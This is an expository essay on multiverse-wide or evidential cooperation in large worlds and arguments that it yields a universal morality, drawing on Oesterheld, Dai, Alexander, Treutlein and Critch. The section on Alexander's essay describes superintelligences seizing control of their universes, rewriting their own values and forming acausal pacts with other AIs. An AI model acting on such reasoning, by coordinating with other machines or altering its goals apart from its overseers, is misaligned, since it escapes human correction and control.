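# Multiverse-wide cooperation and the case for a universal morality

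## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Multiverse-wide cooperation is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. According to the proposal, agents in a very large universe can cooperate even if they are too far apart ever to affect one another, as long as they reason in similar ways. Each agent gives some weight to what the others value, and treats its own decision to do so as evidence that the others are doing the same. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) was the first long treatment of the idea, which later writers mostly call evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The literature is still small, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, does not currently treat the subject as a research priority, according to its *Overview* of the work so far.

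A few writers go further and argue that this kind of cooperation leads to a universal morality. Suppose that agents who reason alike do best by cooperating, and that full cooperation means pursuing one compromise between the values of all the participants, meaning every agent who reasons this way and can gain from cooperating. Then the participants would all follow the same ethic, wherever they lived and however different their original values, and that ethic would be a universal morality. Oesterheld defends the idea of a single compromise, arguing that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of the participants' goals. *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics*, a short proposal for a research institute, states the conclusion most boldly. It infers from Oesterheld's work that there is "one optimal system of ethics" and that this system "would solve ethics for all practical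 purposes". Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, reaches a similar conclusion, half in jest, by imagining a pact among superintelligent machines.

### Superrationality and the donation game

Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term superrationality in 1983 for choosing as if one's choice determines, or is strong evidence of, what similar reasoners choose. The "super" refers to inclusiveness, as in "superorganism", not to exceptional intelligence.

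Oesterheld explains the idea with a game adapted from Hofstadter's. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. Replying C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while replying D adds $5 to the player's own. They play once, and each cares only about her own bank balance. They also learn from the letter that the organiser picked them because they think alike about strange problems like this one.

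Suppose that k of the other 19 players reply C. A player who replies C then receives 2k dollars, and one who replies D receives 2k + 5. D is therefore better by $5 whatever the others do, and on the usual analysis that decides the matter. Yet if all twenty players reason this way, each ends up with $5, whereas universal cooperation would have paid each of them 19 × $2 = $38. (A lone defector gets the highest possible payoff, $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.)

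The case for C is easiest to see when the other players are exact copies of oneself in the same circumstances. If the copies decide deterministically, they will all make the same choice, so each gets $38 if they choose C and $5 if they do not. Oesterheld then considers near-copies, such as one who has forgotten a childhood memory or one who received the letter in a different typeface. It would be odd if either difference changed the answer. The correlation between the players' decisions weakens as differences accumulate, but it stays strong as long as the differences do not affect the reasoning itself.

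Let p be the probability that a given other player cooperates, given that I cooperate, and q the probability given that I defect. My expected payoff is 38p dollars if I cooperate and 38q + 5 dollars if I defect, so cooperating is better when p − q is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. The players can therefore be far from exact copies of one another, as long as cooperating rather than defecting raises a player's estimate of the chance that another cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points.

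Hofstadter anticipated that this would sound like telepathy to some readers, and compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. The children do not choose the answer, and nobody is surprised when those who divide correctly all get 39. In the same way, if there is one rational reply to the letter, rational players will all find it. Oesterheld prefers to rely on similarity of reasoning, because outside thought experiments no organiser certifies that everyone is rational. He also doubts that real correlations will often be as strong as those in the game.

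### Causal and evidential decision theory

The disagreement about the letter reflects a more general one about rational choice. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. One player's reply has no effect on anyone else's, so the causal theorist sends D, even if the other players are her copies. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the results an agent should expect on learning that she has taken them. A player who replies C has evidence that 19 people who think as she does will also reply C, so the evidential theorist sends C if the correlation is strong enough. Several newer theories also favour C. Under functional decision theory, for instance, an agent chooses as though she were setting the output of the reasoning procedure she shares with her copies.

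The causal view has been more popular among philosophers. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. In a survey published in 2014, which Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers endorsed taking both boxes, the causal answer, and about 20% endorsed taking only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to endorse taking both.

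Causal decision theory supports cooperation in some cases. If an agent who accepts the theory knows tonight that someone will copy her before tomorrow's game, she has reason to commit now to cooperating, because her commitment will cause the copies to cooperate too. She cannot influence distant civilisations this way, because they do not descend from her and her commitment has no causal effect on them. Multiverse-wide cooperation in its full form therefore requires rejecting causal decision theory.

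An experiment cannot decide between evidential and causal decision theory. Imagine that a player cooperates with 19 copies of herself and they each collect $38. The evidential theorist approves of her choice. The causal theorist answers that the copies were going to cooperate anyway, so she would have had $43 if she had defected. The two agree about everything that happened and disagree only about what would have happened if she had defected, which nobody can observe. Experiments can show how people behave (most of Hofstadter's participants defected) but not which behaviour is rational, so the first premise of the universal-morality argument has to rest on philosophical argument alone.

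The argument also requires that a player know little else about the others, since only then is her own choice informative about theirs. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker who has become very good at predicting replies tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own reply then adds almost nothing to what she knows, so she no longer has an evidential reason to cooperate, at least if she had not committed herself beforehand. People on Earth usually have plenty of such information about one another but hardly any about agents beyond the observable universe, which is why the discussion moves so quickly from the letter game to the wider universe.

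### The large-universe premise

The argument requires so many agents that some of them think about such problems much as we do. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" loosely for any universe large enough to contain that many, and physicists have proposed several ways ours might be that large.

The least exotic kind of multiverse is a space that goes on forever. We can see only the region whose light has had time to reach us. Measurements of that region are consistent with infinite space, though no measurement of finite precision could prove that space is infinite. In the theory of eternal inflation, rapid expansion keeps producing new universes, some with different physical constants. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world continually splits into branches that no longer interact. Many-worlds gives even a causal decision theorist a limited reason to cooperate, because an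 agent's future branches all descend from her present self, and a resolution she makes today carries over into them.

Any one of these would be enough, and none is certain. Oesterheld adds a prudential argument for those who are undecided. Someone who gives even odds to a universe full of other civilisations should still focus mainly on that possibility, because her decision would influence far more there. The argument fails for some values. A person who wants to raise the average welfare of all beings has more influence in a small universe, so by the same reasoning she should act as though the universe were small. A universe can also be too large. If every possible world exists, everything happens somewhere whatever anyone does, and it is hard to see how one action could be better than another.

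Given enough agents, some will be in much the same position as the players with the letter. Oesterheld's example is an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or help create a society with happy lives, art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and interesting lives. Her world already has plenty of both, but it also has wars and loneliness that she could relieve with little sacrifice. Neither agent can affect the other, but if they reason alike, the first agent's decision to help create the society is evidence that the second will relieve the suffering. Both then do better by their own standards than if each had pursued only her own goal.

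The example depends on both agents caring about what happens in places they will never see. An agent who cares only about her own galaxy has nothing to gain, however closely her thinking resembles the other agent's. The two must also reason alike but want different things, because agents with the same goals would have nothing to trade. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes the general policy as pursuing "a mixture of everyone's goals in all universes".

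In acausal trade, a related idea, agents who cannot communicate benefit each other, each acting on a prediction or model of the other. Oesterheld regards superrational cooperation as a special case in which the agents rely on their similarity instead of a model. Humans can therefore cooperate in this way, even though they cannot simulate an alien mind.

### Utility functions and their arbitrary scale

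Describing a mixture of goals requires a way to represent goals. The standard tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers and, when the results are uncertain, prefers the option with the higher expected number. The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary. If a function u represents an agent's preferences, then a·u + b also does, for any positive number a and any number b. Similarly, the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which have different zeros and degrees of different sizes.

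For one agent this hardly matters. The trouble begins when someone adds two agents' functions together. In a cake-sharing example of Oesterheld's, one agent values strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla, and another values them equally. With s and v for the amounts each receives, we can write their utilities as 4s + v and s + v. Whoever wants the largest total will give all the strawberry cake to the first agent and can give the vanilla to either. Now multiply the second function by ten, to get 10s + 10v. It represents exactly the same preferences, and the second agent would make exactly the same choices as before. But the largest total now comes from giving her all the cake of both kinds. (Changing b has no such effect, since a constant added to every outcome leaves their order as it was.)

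This difficulty did not show in the donation game because every payoff was in dollars. An agent who cares about suffering and one who cares about art have no such common unit. The figures of 1 and 100 in the earlier example require one, as Oesterheld acknowledges, but the agents' preferences do not provide it.

### What might converge

The claim that agents would all adopt one morality can mean several things, and an argument for one meaning may not support the others. The earlier example of two distant agents can help distinguish these meanings.

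Two beings might come to act alike for different reasons. For example, both might leave younger civilisations undisturbed, one because she thinks interference is wrong and the other because she hopes to be treated the same way. In *acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) expects some beings to uphold widely shared norms as a means to something else and others to uphold them for their own sake.

Convergence of adopted goal goes further. Both agents direct their efforts, and perhaps their machines, at the same weighted sum of concern for suffering and concern for art, but each still does so to serve her original goal. If she learned that the universe contained nobody else, she would have no reason to continue. Oesterheld sees an advantage in letting an AI work out the compromise itself, because the AI could drop the policy if it made this discovery.

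A convergence of ultimate values would last after the discovery, because the lover of art would have come to care about suffering for its own sake and would keep relieving it even in an otherwise empty universe.

Convergence of moral belief is different again, because both agents might conclude that suffering is bad whether or not anyone objects to it, while one of them is still moved only by art. In *llm alignment ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue with tutor vals, the AI safety researcher davidad expects independent minds to "discover and broadly agree to" principles of valuing consciousness and compassion. Oesterheld's argument does not support this kind of convergence and was not meant to. In a footnote, Oesterheld denies that moral theories can be objectively true.

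Agreement of any of these kinds can have too little content to matter. Every participant could accept "follow the fair compromise" without knowing what it requires, and almost no moral view conflicts with "avoid pointless destruction". Convergence is substantive when the shared ethic is definite enough to rule out some serious moral views. For example, convergence would be substantive if the ethic settled whether creating many happy lives can make up for a few miserable ones, because thoughtful people disagree about this and the ethic would rule out one of their answers.

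### Questions for judging the claim

Does bargaining among agents who reason alike lead to one shared goal, or only to scattered favours? Could the wish to agree produce shared norms by a separate route? *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) suggests it could, using games in which very diverse beings all try to return the same moral verdict. If there is a compromise, do the premises determine its content, given that utilities have no natural scale? Whose values does it include, and would it resemble human morality?

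It also matters whether the participants would form one coalition or many. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't, which would remove most of the reason to compromise. If a single compromise did emerge, would it be the agreement that moral realists expect rational beings to reach, or what an ideally informed and impartial observer would approve? Should it change the goals people give to an AI?

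## How bargaining could lead to one shared goal

Eight years before Oesterheld's paper, Wei Dai raised the idea that agents everywhere might adopt one goal in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong. Dai is a computer engineer best known for an early proposal for digital money. The comment appeared below his post on uncertainty about one's own place in the world, which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 June 2009. Dai asked whether all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents, including those in other possible worlds, ought to "do a global trade and adopt a single set of preferences". Issawiki, a personal wiki, quotes the remark on its page about Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*.

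Dai began with two agents in the same world who know each other's source code, so each can check what the other will do. If both replace their own preferences with a common set, they are in effect cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the donation game. Agents in different possible worlds could do the same if they have identified each other. If agents repeat this step often enough, or make a single trade that covers everyone, they all end up with the same preferences. Dai posed this as a question, and added that the common preferences might not take the form of maximising expected utility.

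### The argument step by step

Later writers supplied more of the reasoning between cooperation and a common goal. Assembled from their work, the argument has six steps.

1. Agents who reason alike do better if each gives some weight to the others' values. This assumes a decision theory on which one's own choice counts as evidence about theirs, a universe with enough such agents, and agents who care about distant places and can help one another cheaply.
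2. They do best under an agreement that is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off unless somebody else were worse off. This assumes that they can all find such an agreement separately and will not settle for less.
3. To reach a Pareto optimal agreement, they must all act on the same weighted sum of their utility functions. This assumes that each of them ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
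4. They will all arrive at the same weights, and those weights will be impartial. This assumes that similar reasoning leads to one set of weights.
5. Each participant then pursues the sum in her own part of the universe. This assumes that the value of what she does there does not depend on what the others do elsewhere.
6. Every agent who reasons well takes part, so the sum is a universal goal, and its impartiality makes it a morality. This assumes one coalition instead of several, and a view of morality on which impartial concern for the participants is enough.

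Alexander's essay covers nearly the whole argument in a few paragraphs. Oesterheld argues much more carefully, but only for the steps that lead to a shared, impartial sum.

### Alexander's pact of superintelligences

Alexander posted the essay on 1 April 2018, which was April Fools' Day and fell during Passover. He used the occasion to argue that God exists, in the form of a coalition of machines.

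The argument starts from acausal trade. Two players in separate rooms face a prisoner's dilemma, and each has a computer that can perfectly simulate the other's brain. If each only predicts the other's move and responds to it, both defect. But each can also propose a deal to the simulated opponent and see whether she would accept and keep it. The same negotiation happens in both rooms, so the players can agree to cooperate without communicating.

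One technical problem is that a full simulation of the other player has to include her simulation of the first player, which includes another simulation, and so on forever. Oesterheld points to work on computer programs that read each other's source code and cooperate, which shows that agents can sometimes avoid this regress. Critch suggests in *acausal normalcy* that the agents could instead write arguments or formal proofs about each other, since these can refer to each other without an infinite chain of simulations.

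Alexander next describes a way for powerful machines to avoid war. LessWrong's page on *value handshakes* takes its definition from this passage. In his example, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, the war would consume resources, might leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and might provoke the loser into destroying everything. But both machines can predict the result, and if they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they can instead both rewrite themselves into a machine that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This is better than splitting the territory, because the merged machine can use each resource for whatever it suits best.

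A merged machine that weights two goals 60–40 may not divide its resources 60–40. Suppose that a tonne of matter makes either a thousand paperclips or a thousand thumbtacks, and that the machine maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks. Every tonne then scores 600 as paperclips and 400 as thumbtacks, so the machine makes only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would have done better to fight for its 40% chance. The merger works for both if some matter is much better suited to thumbtacks, or if each AI cares less about further items the more it already has. For example, if each AI's utility is the logarithm of the number of items it wants, the merged machine uses exactly 60% of the matter for paperclips. The parties therefore cannot simply copy the weights in a compromise from their bargaining power, and how to choose those weights is a separate problem.

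Alexander then extends the handshake to the multiverse. In the essay, every universe with life eventually produces a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, which takes control of that universe. It can't reach other universes, but it can work out from first principles what many of them contain. A machine that wants to protect sentient beings might turn an uninhabited star into paperclips, and in return a paperclip maximiser in another universe would spare a young civilisation. Arranging every such exchange separately would be inefficient, so each machine could instead estimate which superintelligences exist, calculate how they would negotiate, and replace its own values with an average of everyone's. Alexander thinks that joining this pact is always better than staying out, and that every sane superintelligence would therefore join. But two machines could also shake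 hands only with each other, an objection raised on Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed*.

Because the machines rewrite themselves, the pact would make their ultimate values converge. But the argument requires only that they adopt the same goal, with each machine pursuing the average of their values as a means to its own ends.

#### From power to equality

In the paperclip and thumbtack case, a stronger party gets more weight, so a morality of that kind would favour the powerful. Alexander tries to remove this bias with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it gives you a million dollars only if it predicts that you would have paid it $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $5.

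Paying gains you nothing now, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $499,997.50 on average (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5). A person who pays is being updateless, meaning she acts on the policy she would have chosen before learning her own position. Two months after the "global trade" remark, Dai published the post that introduced updateless decision theory, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

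Alexander applies the same reasoning to power. A strong superintelligence might have turned out weak, and it would then have wanted the strong to take its values fully into account. So the strong may agree to give the weak more weight than their strength would earn them. If they give everyone equal weight, the pact maximises the total utility of everyone willing to join. The result depends greatly on whether "everyone" means every living being or only the superintelligences. For utilitarians, who hold that we ought to produce the greatest total welfare, maximising total utility is the moral law, so Alexander concludes that the pact and the moral law are identical.

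The move to equal weights is the weakest part of this reasoning. An updateless agent has to decide which earlier state of ignorance to reason from, and different choices give different policies. The commentary on *The Hour I First Believed* reports that Dai uses such reasoning to care less about "astronomical waste", the value lost when civilisation fails to use the resources of space, while the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky uses it to give more weight to long-term worldviews. The commentary also describes a superintelligence whose values are so complicated that it could not have become powerful in any version of history. A powerful machine can't reason that their roles might have been reversed, so it is unclear why it should count the weak one equally.

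### Why the compromise would be a weighted sum

Oesterheld's argument requires only that agents' decisions correlate, without any simulations or conquering machines. In the donation game all the players were in the same position, so each could tell what her own choice indicated about the others. This is much harder when agents have different resources and want different things. An agent who does a certain amount of good for a stranger's cause then has to work out how much good to expect for her own.

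Each agent also tries to work out what the others will conclude, while they try to work out what she will conclude. For this reason, Treutlein, in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no sharp line between this kind of cooperation and acausal trade, and models the problem as bargaining, even though nobody negotiates.

Oesterheld's solution is to choose a goal first and actions afterwards. Agents who reason alike may face very different options, so an agent can infer little from her own action about what the others will do. But if she decides to weigh everyone's interests in a certain way, she has some reason to think the others will do the same. She therefore looks for a compromise utility function, a single goal that all the participants could adopt.

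To find its form, Oesterheld uses a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 in work on social welfare. (Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, but others later gave correct ones.) It rests on a Pareto assumption. Take any two prospects P and Q, each of which may involve chance. If every participant likes P at least as much as Q, then the compromise must also rank P at least as high as Q. Suppose too that each participant maximises expected utility, and that the compromise itself has this form. Then the compromise utility function u* must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the participants' utility functions u₁ to uₙ:

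u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here the weights λ₁ to λₙ are zero or positive.

When all the participants are indifferent between two prospects, the Pareto assumption applies in both directions, so the compromise must rank them equally. Its value can therefore depend only on how much utility each participant expects. Because the compromise follows expected utility, it must also value a fair coin toss between two outcomes at the average of their values. A function of the participants' expected utilities that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The Pareto assumption also means that no weight needs to be negative, since a gain to one participant that leaves nobody else worse off can't make an outcome worse.

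Harsanyi's assumptions exclude some moral views. If a coin toss would give one of two agents 10 and the other nothing, each expects 5 from it, so both prefer it to getting 4 for certain. Someone who wanted the worse-off agent to do as well as possible would choose the certain 4, because the toss is sure to leave one agent with nothing. The assumptions rule out that choice. If a participant values equality, the compromise gives it weight as one of the things she wants, but it gives no separate weight to equality among the participants. An egalitarian could deny that the compromise must follow expected utility, a possibility that Dai's remark left open.

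The theorem puts almost no constraint on the weights, so the case for impartiality needs a separate argument. Oesterheld points out that an agent could satisfy the theorem by giving all the weight to her own utility function.

### How each participant can act alone

A shared goal would be of little use if pursuing it required a joint plan, because the participants cannot communicate, they know different things about the universe, and a plan that would be perfect if everyone followed it might be disastrous if some did not. Oesterheld therefore concentrates on additive utility functions, in which each participant's conduct contributes separately to the total.

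For additive utilities, let uᵢⱼ be what participant j's conduct contributes to participant i's utility. The utility of i is then the sum of these contributions over all the participants. If we put these sums into the compromise and collect everything that depends on j, we get

λ₁u₁ⱼ + λ₂u₂ⱼ + … + λₙuₙⱼ

Participant j can maximise this amount in her own part of the universe without knowing what anyone else is doing. If everyone does so, the overall total is as large as it can be.

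The assumption often fails on Earth. For example, whether a driver should keep left depends on which side other drivers keep to. The assumption is more plausible for regions that cannot affect each other, and it holds there for someone who wants the greatest total happiness. Even then, it fails for someone who cares about average happiness or, perhaps, biodiversity. It also fails for someone who wants a theorem to have at least one proof somewhere in the multiverse, because a second proof adds nothing.

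In such cases, even a perfectly shared goal may not determine what each person should do. In a puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, a trillionaire makes an offer to 20 people. If exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. All 20 can agree that exactly five should reply, but this does not settle which five. If they are all in the same position, the best they can do is each reply with a probability of one in four, which gives only about a 20% chance that exactly five reply.

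### Why favouring oneself wastes gains

An agent might accept all this and still give her own values extra weight. To illustrate Oesterheld's argument against doing so, suppose Maya and Tom are in symmetrical situations, so we can measure their utilities on a common scale. Each can either keep something worth 10 to them or give the other person something worth 12 to that person. Both have adopted a compromise, but each gives 60% of the weight to their own values and 40% to the other's.

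Keeping then scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, while giving scores 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so both keep and each gets 10. With equal weights, keeping scores 5 and giving scores 6, so both give and each gets 12. At 60–40, they would give only if the gift were worth more than 15 to the recipient, so they would miss every opportunity worth between 10 and 15. With any smaller bias, they would miss fewer opportunities but still some.

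Oesterheld sees this as an extension of the original case for cooperating. Biased agents have left gains unclaimed, so they have reason to trade again, and can go on doing so until their separate compromises approach one impartial sum. Maya cannot hope to be the only one with a bias either, because her decision to favour her own values is evidence that similar reasoners will favour theirs. (Impartial weights do not guarantee equal influence, though. If the participants have little idea what some agent values, her values will seldom change what they do.)

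The waste arises because Maya and Tom maximise different sums, and it would also disappear if they shared an unequal one. Suppose that both give 60% of the weight to Maya's values and 40% to Tom's. Maya keeps her 10. Tom gives her 12, because by their shared standard the gift scores 7.2 and keeping scores 4. She ends up with 22 and he gets nothing. This result is also Pareto optimal, since any change that helped Tom would leave Maya with less. Efficiency requires a shared sum, but the case for equal weights here is that their situations are symmetric and that Tom has no reason to accept a bargain that leaves him with nothing.

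Oesterheld was "moderately confident" that every biased compromise wastes gains, but had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved that all cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum to reach a Pareto optimal outcome. One of Treutlein's examples helps show why. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the number of units the two of them spend on her goals. An agent who spends y units on Bob's goals produces √(2y) of utility for him, so the returns diminish.

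If each uses all their units on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. But Alice's first unit would do far more for Bob than his own fifth unit does. She can help him while giving up little herself, and he can use some of his units to help her in return. Both can keep gaining from such trades until each can turn Alice's utility into Bob's at the same rate.

If Alice and Bob maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, their rates are equal. Suppose both maximise Alice's utility plus twice Bob's. Each then spends 2 units on Bob and the rest on Alice, which gives Alice 11 and Bob 4, so both are better off than before. If they weight Bob's utility by about 1.7 instead of 2, Alice gets 12 and Bob about 3.5, which also leaves both better off than before. The proof shows that they need to maximise a common sum, but it doesn't determine which one.

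Efficiency alone also doesn't show that anyone adopts the sum as a goal. In economic theory, trade in an ideal market leads to an outcome that maximises some weighted sum of the traders' utilities, with more weight for the rich. But no trader aims at that sum, and nobody would infer that buyers and sellers share a morality. Traders can pursue their own interests because prices and contracts coordinate them. Agents in different universes have no prices or contracts, so if one of them pursues only her own interests, nothing will steer her towards what others want. She has to aim at the common sum herself, which makes the argument for a shared goal stronger here than in ordinary trade.

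### One goal, different conduct

Participants can share a goal and still do different things. They all use the same weights but have different options, and because utilities are additive, each participant can apply the weights to the options she has. These options may differ greatly between universes, especially if some have different physical laws, and participants would then usually serve the common goal best by specialising.

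Suppose that people who care only about widgets live in a universe where a star's worth of matter makes either one widget or 50 diamonds. People who care only about diamonds live in another universe, where the same amount makes either one diamond or 50 widgets. If each group makes only what it wants, it gets one item per star. If both groups instead adopt the shared goal of maximizing the total number of widgets and diamonds across the two universes, the widget lovers make diamonds and the diamond lovers make widgets. Each group then gets 50 of the items it wants for every star the other group uses.

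Oesterheld's example of the suffering reducer and the lover of art showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* describes the general form, in which a universal law would contain many conditional rules, each for what agents should do if their universe has a certain kind of resource.

How far universes should specialise depends on what the participants value. Some values are easy to combine. Many agents might be content with any world whose inhabitants lead reasonably happy lives, in which case many universes could produce much the same thing. Others might want one small monument in every universe, which would take up almost no space. But if most participants want as much as possible of some particular good, universes will specialise more the more they differ in which goods they are suited to produce. People in different universes might then act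 so differently that their behaviour would show no common morality, even if they were all following the same one.

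## How the wish to agree could lead to shared moral norms

An agent who follows the bargaining argument has to estimate what everyone else values and then pursue the weighted total. A second route to a shared morality requires less of the agent. Critch, a mathematician and part-time researcher at UC Berkeley, expects distant civilisations to arrive at common norms for how to treat one another while each keeps its own goals.

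### From trades to norms

In *acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that a civilisation would do better to work out and produce what the "acausal economy" as a whole values than to arrange acausal trades with one partner at a time, because many partners would reward it at once. Civilisations can also influence what others tolerate, for example by agreeing on rules against harming third parties or by embargoing certain kinds of trade. Critch thinks these agreements about norms matter more than the trades, and that moral philosophers have been roughly working them out for a long time.

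This way of arriving at norms looks circular, since each civilisation's support depends on what the others will support. Critch answers with a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone supports some norm, and write ☐x for "x can be proved". Imagine it is common knowledge that everyone will support the norm if they can prove that a proof of general support would lead to general support. In symbols:

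☐(☐x → x) → x

x then follows by the lemma. If x can be proved, so can the weaker statement ☐x → x, and the rule above then gives x. This argument is itself a proof of ☐x → x, which is all the rule requires, so x is true. A later reviewer of the essay doubts that this is the right model, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the result far beyond toy versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

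The lemma also works for any x, so it does not show which norms civilisations would support. Critch guesses that many of them concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. To respect a boundary is to cross it only with the consent of those on the other side. "Ask before you enter my home" is such a norm, unlike "follow this season's fashions". On a cosmic scale, a norm of this kind would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth. The reviewer finds this plausible but far from clear. Most civilisations might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we can't imagine and share a norm against them that we know nothing about.

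### Meeting in Paris

In the later essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch tries to show how very different beings could pick out the same norms. The argument relies on focal points, also called Schelling points after the economist Thomas Schelling. A focal point is an answer that people expect one another to pick when they want to agree but cannot communicate.

You and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but neither of you has mentioned a place or time. In the first version of Critch's example, you have lost your phone, and your friend may have sent details you can't read. In the second, the phone network and the internet have failed across the city, and this is common knowledge, meaning you both know it, you both know the other knows it, and so on. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon in either case, but with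 much more confidence in the second, because each of you knows the other has to guess too.

In a third version, ten randomly chosen strangers join you, and everyone tries to go where the largest group will be. Critch expects your confidence to rise again, partly because the most common choice in a large group is easier to predict than any one person's. The other reason is that the walk takes effort, so someone who is unsure of the answer may not go. As the group grows, each person becomes surer of the most common answer and more willing to set out. The others can predict this, which makes them surer too. Critch calls this loop the Schelling participation effect. It begins only if people already have a certain minimum of confidence in one answer, which the fame of the Eiffel Tower provides. Critch has tried such questions on groups of strangers, but the essay gives no figures, so the main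 evidence is the reader's own reaction to the three versions.

### From Paris to the cosmos

Critch turns this into a general method, which starts with a population P and a question Q that has a fixed list of answers. The transformed question, S(P,Q), is what P's most common answer to Q would be if its members answered separately, with little or no communication, and if it were common knowledge that they were all trying to give the most common answer. For example, "Is Asia big?" is slightly puzzling because it is unclear what Asia is being compared with. But if a large group of people had to match one another's answers, nearly all of them would confidently say yes.

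For moral questions, Critch uses a population G that contains every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation, including those we could never reach. Its members share no landmarks or history, so they can rely only on general reasoning and on whatever follows from belonging to a civilisation that has survived and grown. Critch calls their answer the cosmic Schelling answer.

The only answers allowed are "good" and "bad", and both apply all else being equal. "Lying is bad" means that lying counts against a plan, even if the plan is still worth carrying out. Critch does not define the two words further, and relies only on the observation that people who call a behaviour good tend to encourage it. His claim is about how real beings would answer a question about an imaginary game, and he does not think that civilisations are really playing it.

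A short argument can serve as a focal point, as the Eiffel Tower did in the Paris example. Suppose an easily recognised argument shows that a norm helps civilisations survive and coordinate as they grow, and there is no equally good argument for the opposite norm. Beings who notice this can expect most of the others to notice it too, and their expectations reinforce one another.

### The case that stealing is bad

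Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines broadly enough that beings without money or property law could understand the question. To steal is to take resources across the boundary of an agent or group capable of cooperating, without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Stable predation does not count, because it is already a settled pattern for the creatures involved. The argument has five steps.

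1. The case for "stealing is bad" is easy to make. Anything with plans and internal structure needs some of that structure to stay in place, and stealing disrupts it. Even in a bacterium, the chemical pathways must not interfere with one another too much.
2. The case for "stealing is good" is hard to make. If a civilisation openly encouraged theft, every part of it would have to guard its supplies against every other part, and long-term plans would suffer. Common ownership would not remove the problem, since people would still need to know who can use what.
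3. The difference between the two cases is easy to notice, even for very different minds.
4. Each being in the game is trying to say what the others will say. Once she has noticed the difference, she can expect them to have noticed it as well, which makes "bad" the obvious choice.
5. "Bad" is therefore the most common answer.

The first two steps rely on a kind of natural selection. If a norm helps civilisations grow, the beings who live under it will make up more of the population. Critch gives special importance to norms that are useful at every scale. A rule against stealing helps neighbours live together, and the same rule between nations or planets helps hold a larger civilisation together. He argues similarly that mutually beneficial trade is good. He does not claim certainty in either case, because a larger civilisation might find a more complicated argument that overturns the simple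 one.

### Simple reasons and complex ones

Critch gives an example in which simple arguments could mislead us. On some question, 10% of beings would say "good" for a simple reason, 20% would say "bad" for another simple reason, and 70% would say "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. An ordinary poll would favor "good" 80% to 20%. But in the game each being has to guess what the others will say, and "bad" leads two to one among those with simple reasons.

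The result depends on what the 70% believe about one another. If they expect most others to have understood the complex reason, they will say "good". If they each think few others have understood it, they will say "bad" to match the rest, and "bad" will win even though four beings in five privately disagree. Critch sees a case for "good", assuming that more successful civilisations understand norms better. Civilisations that could not follow the complex reason, perhaps including ours, might then give the wrong answer.

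A focal answer is therefore the one that beings can most easily expect each other to choose, and there may be better reasons to choose a different one. This does no harm to people trying to meet in Paris, because any meeting place will do if everyone goes there, but it is a serious limitation in ethics unless the whole point of morality is for everyone to agree.

### Recognising, endorsing and obeying a norm

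Beings who know that "stealing is bad" is the focal answer may still steal. Critch distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it (telling oneself or others that it is good) and from adhering to it. In one of his examples, about 1% of the population follows a norm and gains a little from it, while the other 99% have no norm on the matter. That norm could still be the focal answer if beings can easily work out that it is more useful than its opposite. In communities where Critch grew up, most people were having premarital sex, but if they had tried to match one another's answers about it, they would have confidently said that it was bad.

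Beings therefore converge on a belief about how a population would answer under certain rules, but their conduct, goals and ultimate values can still differ. Their moral beliefs can differ too, because a being can identify the focal verdict and think it mistaken, much as Americans who are not Christians can tell which Christian values are focal in their country.

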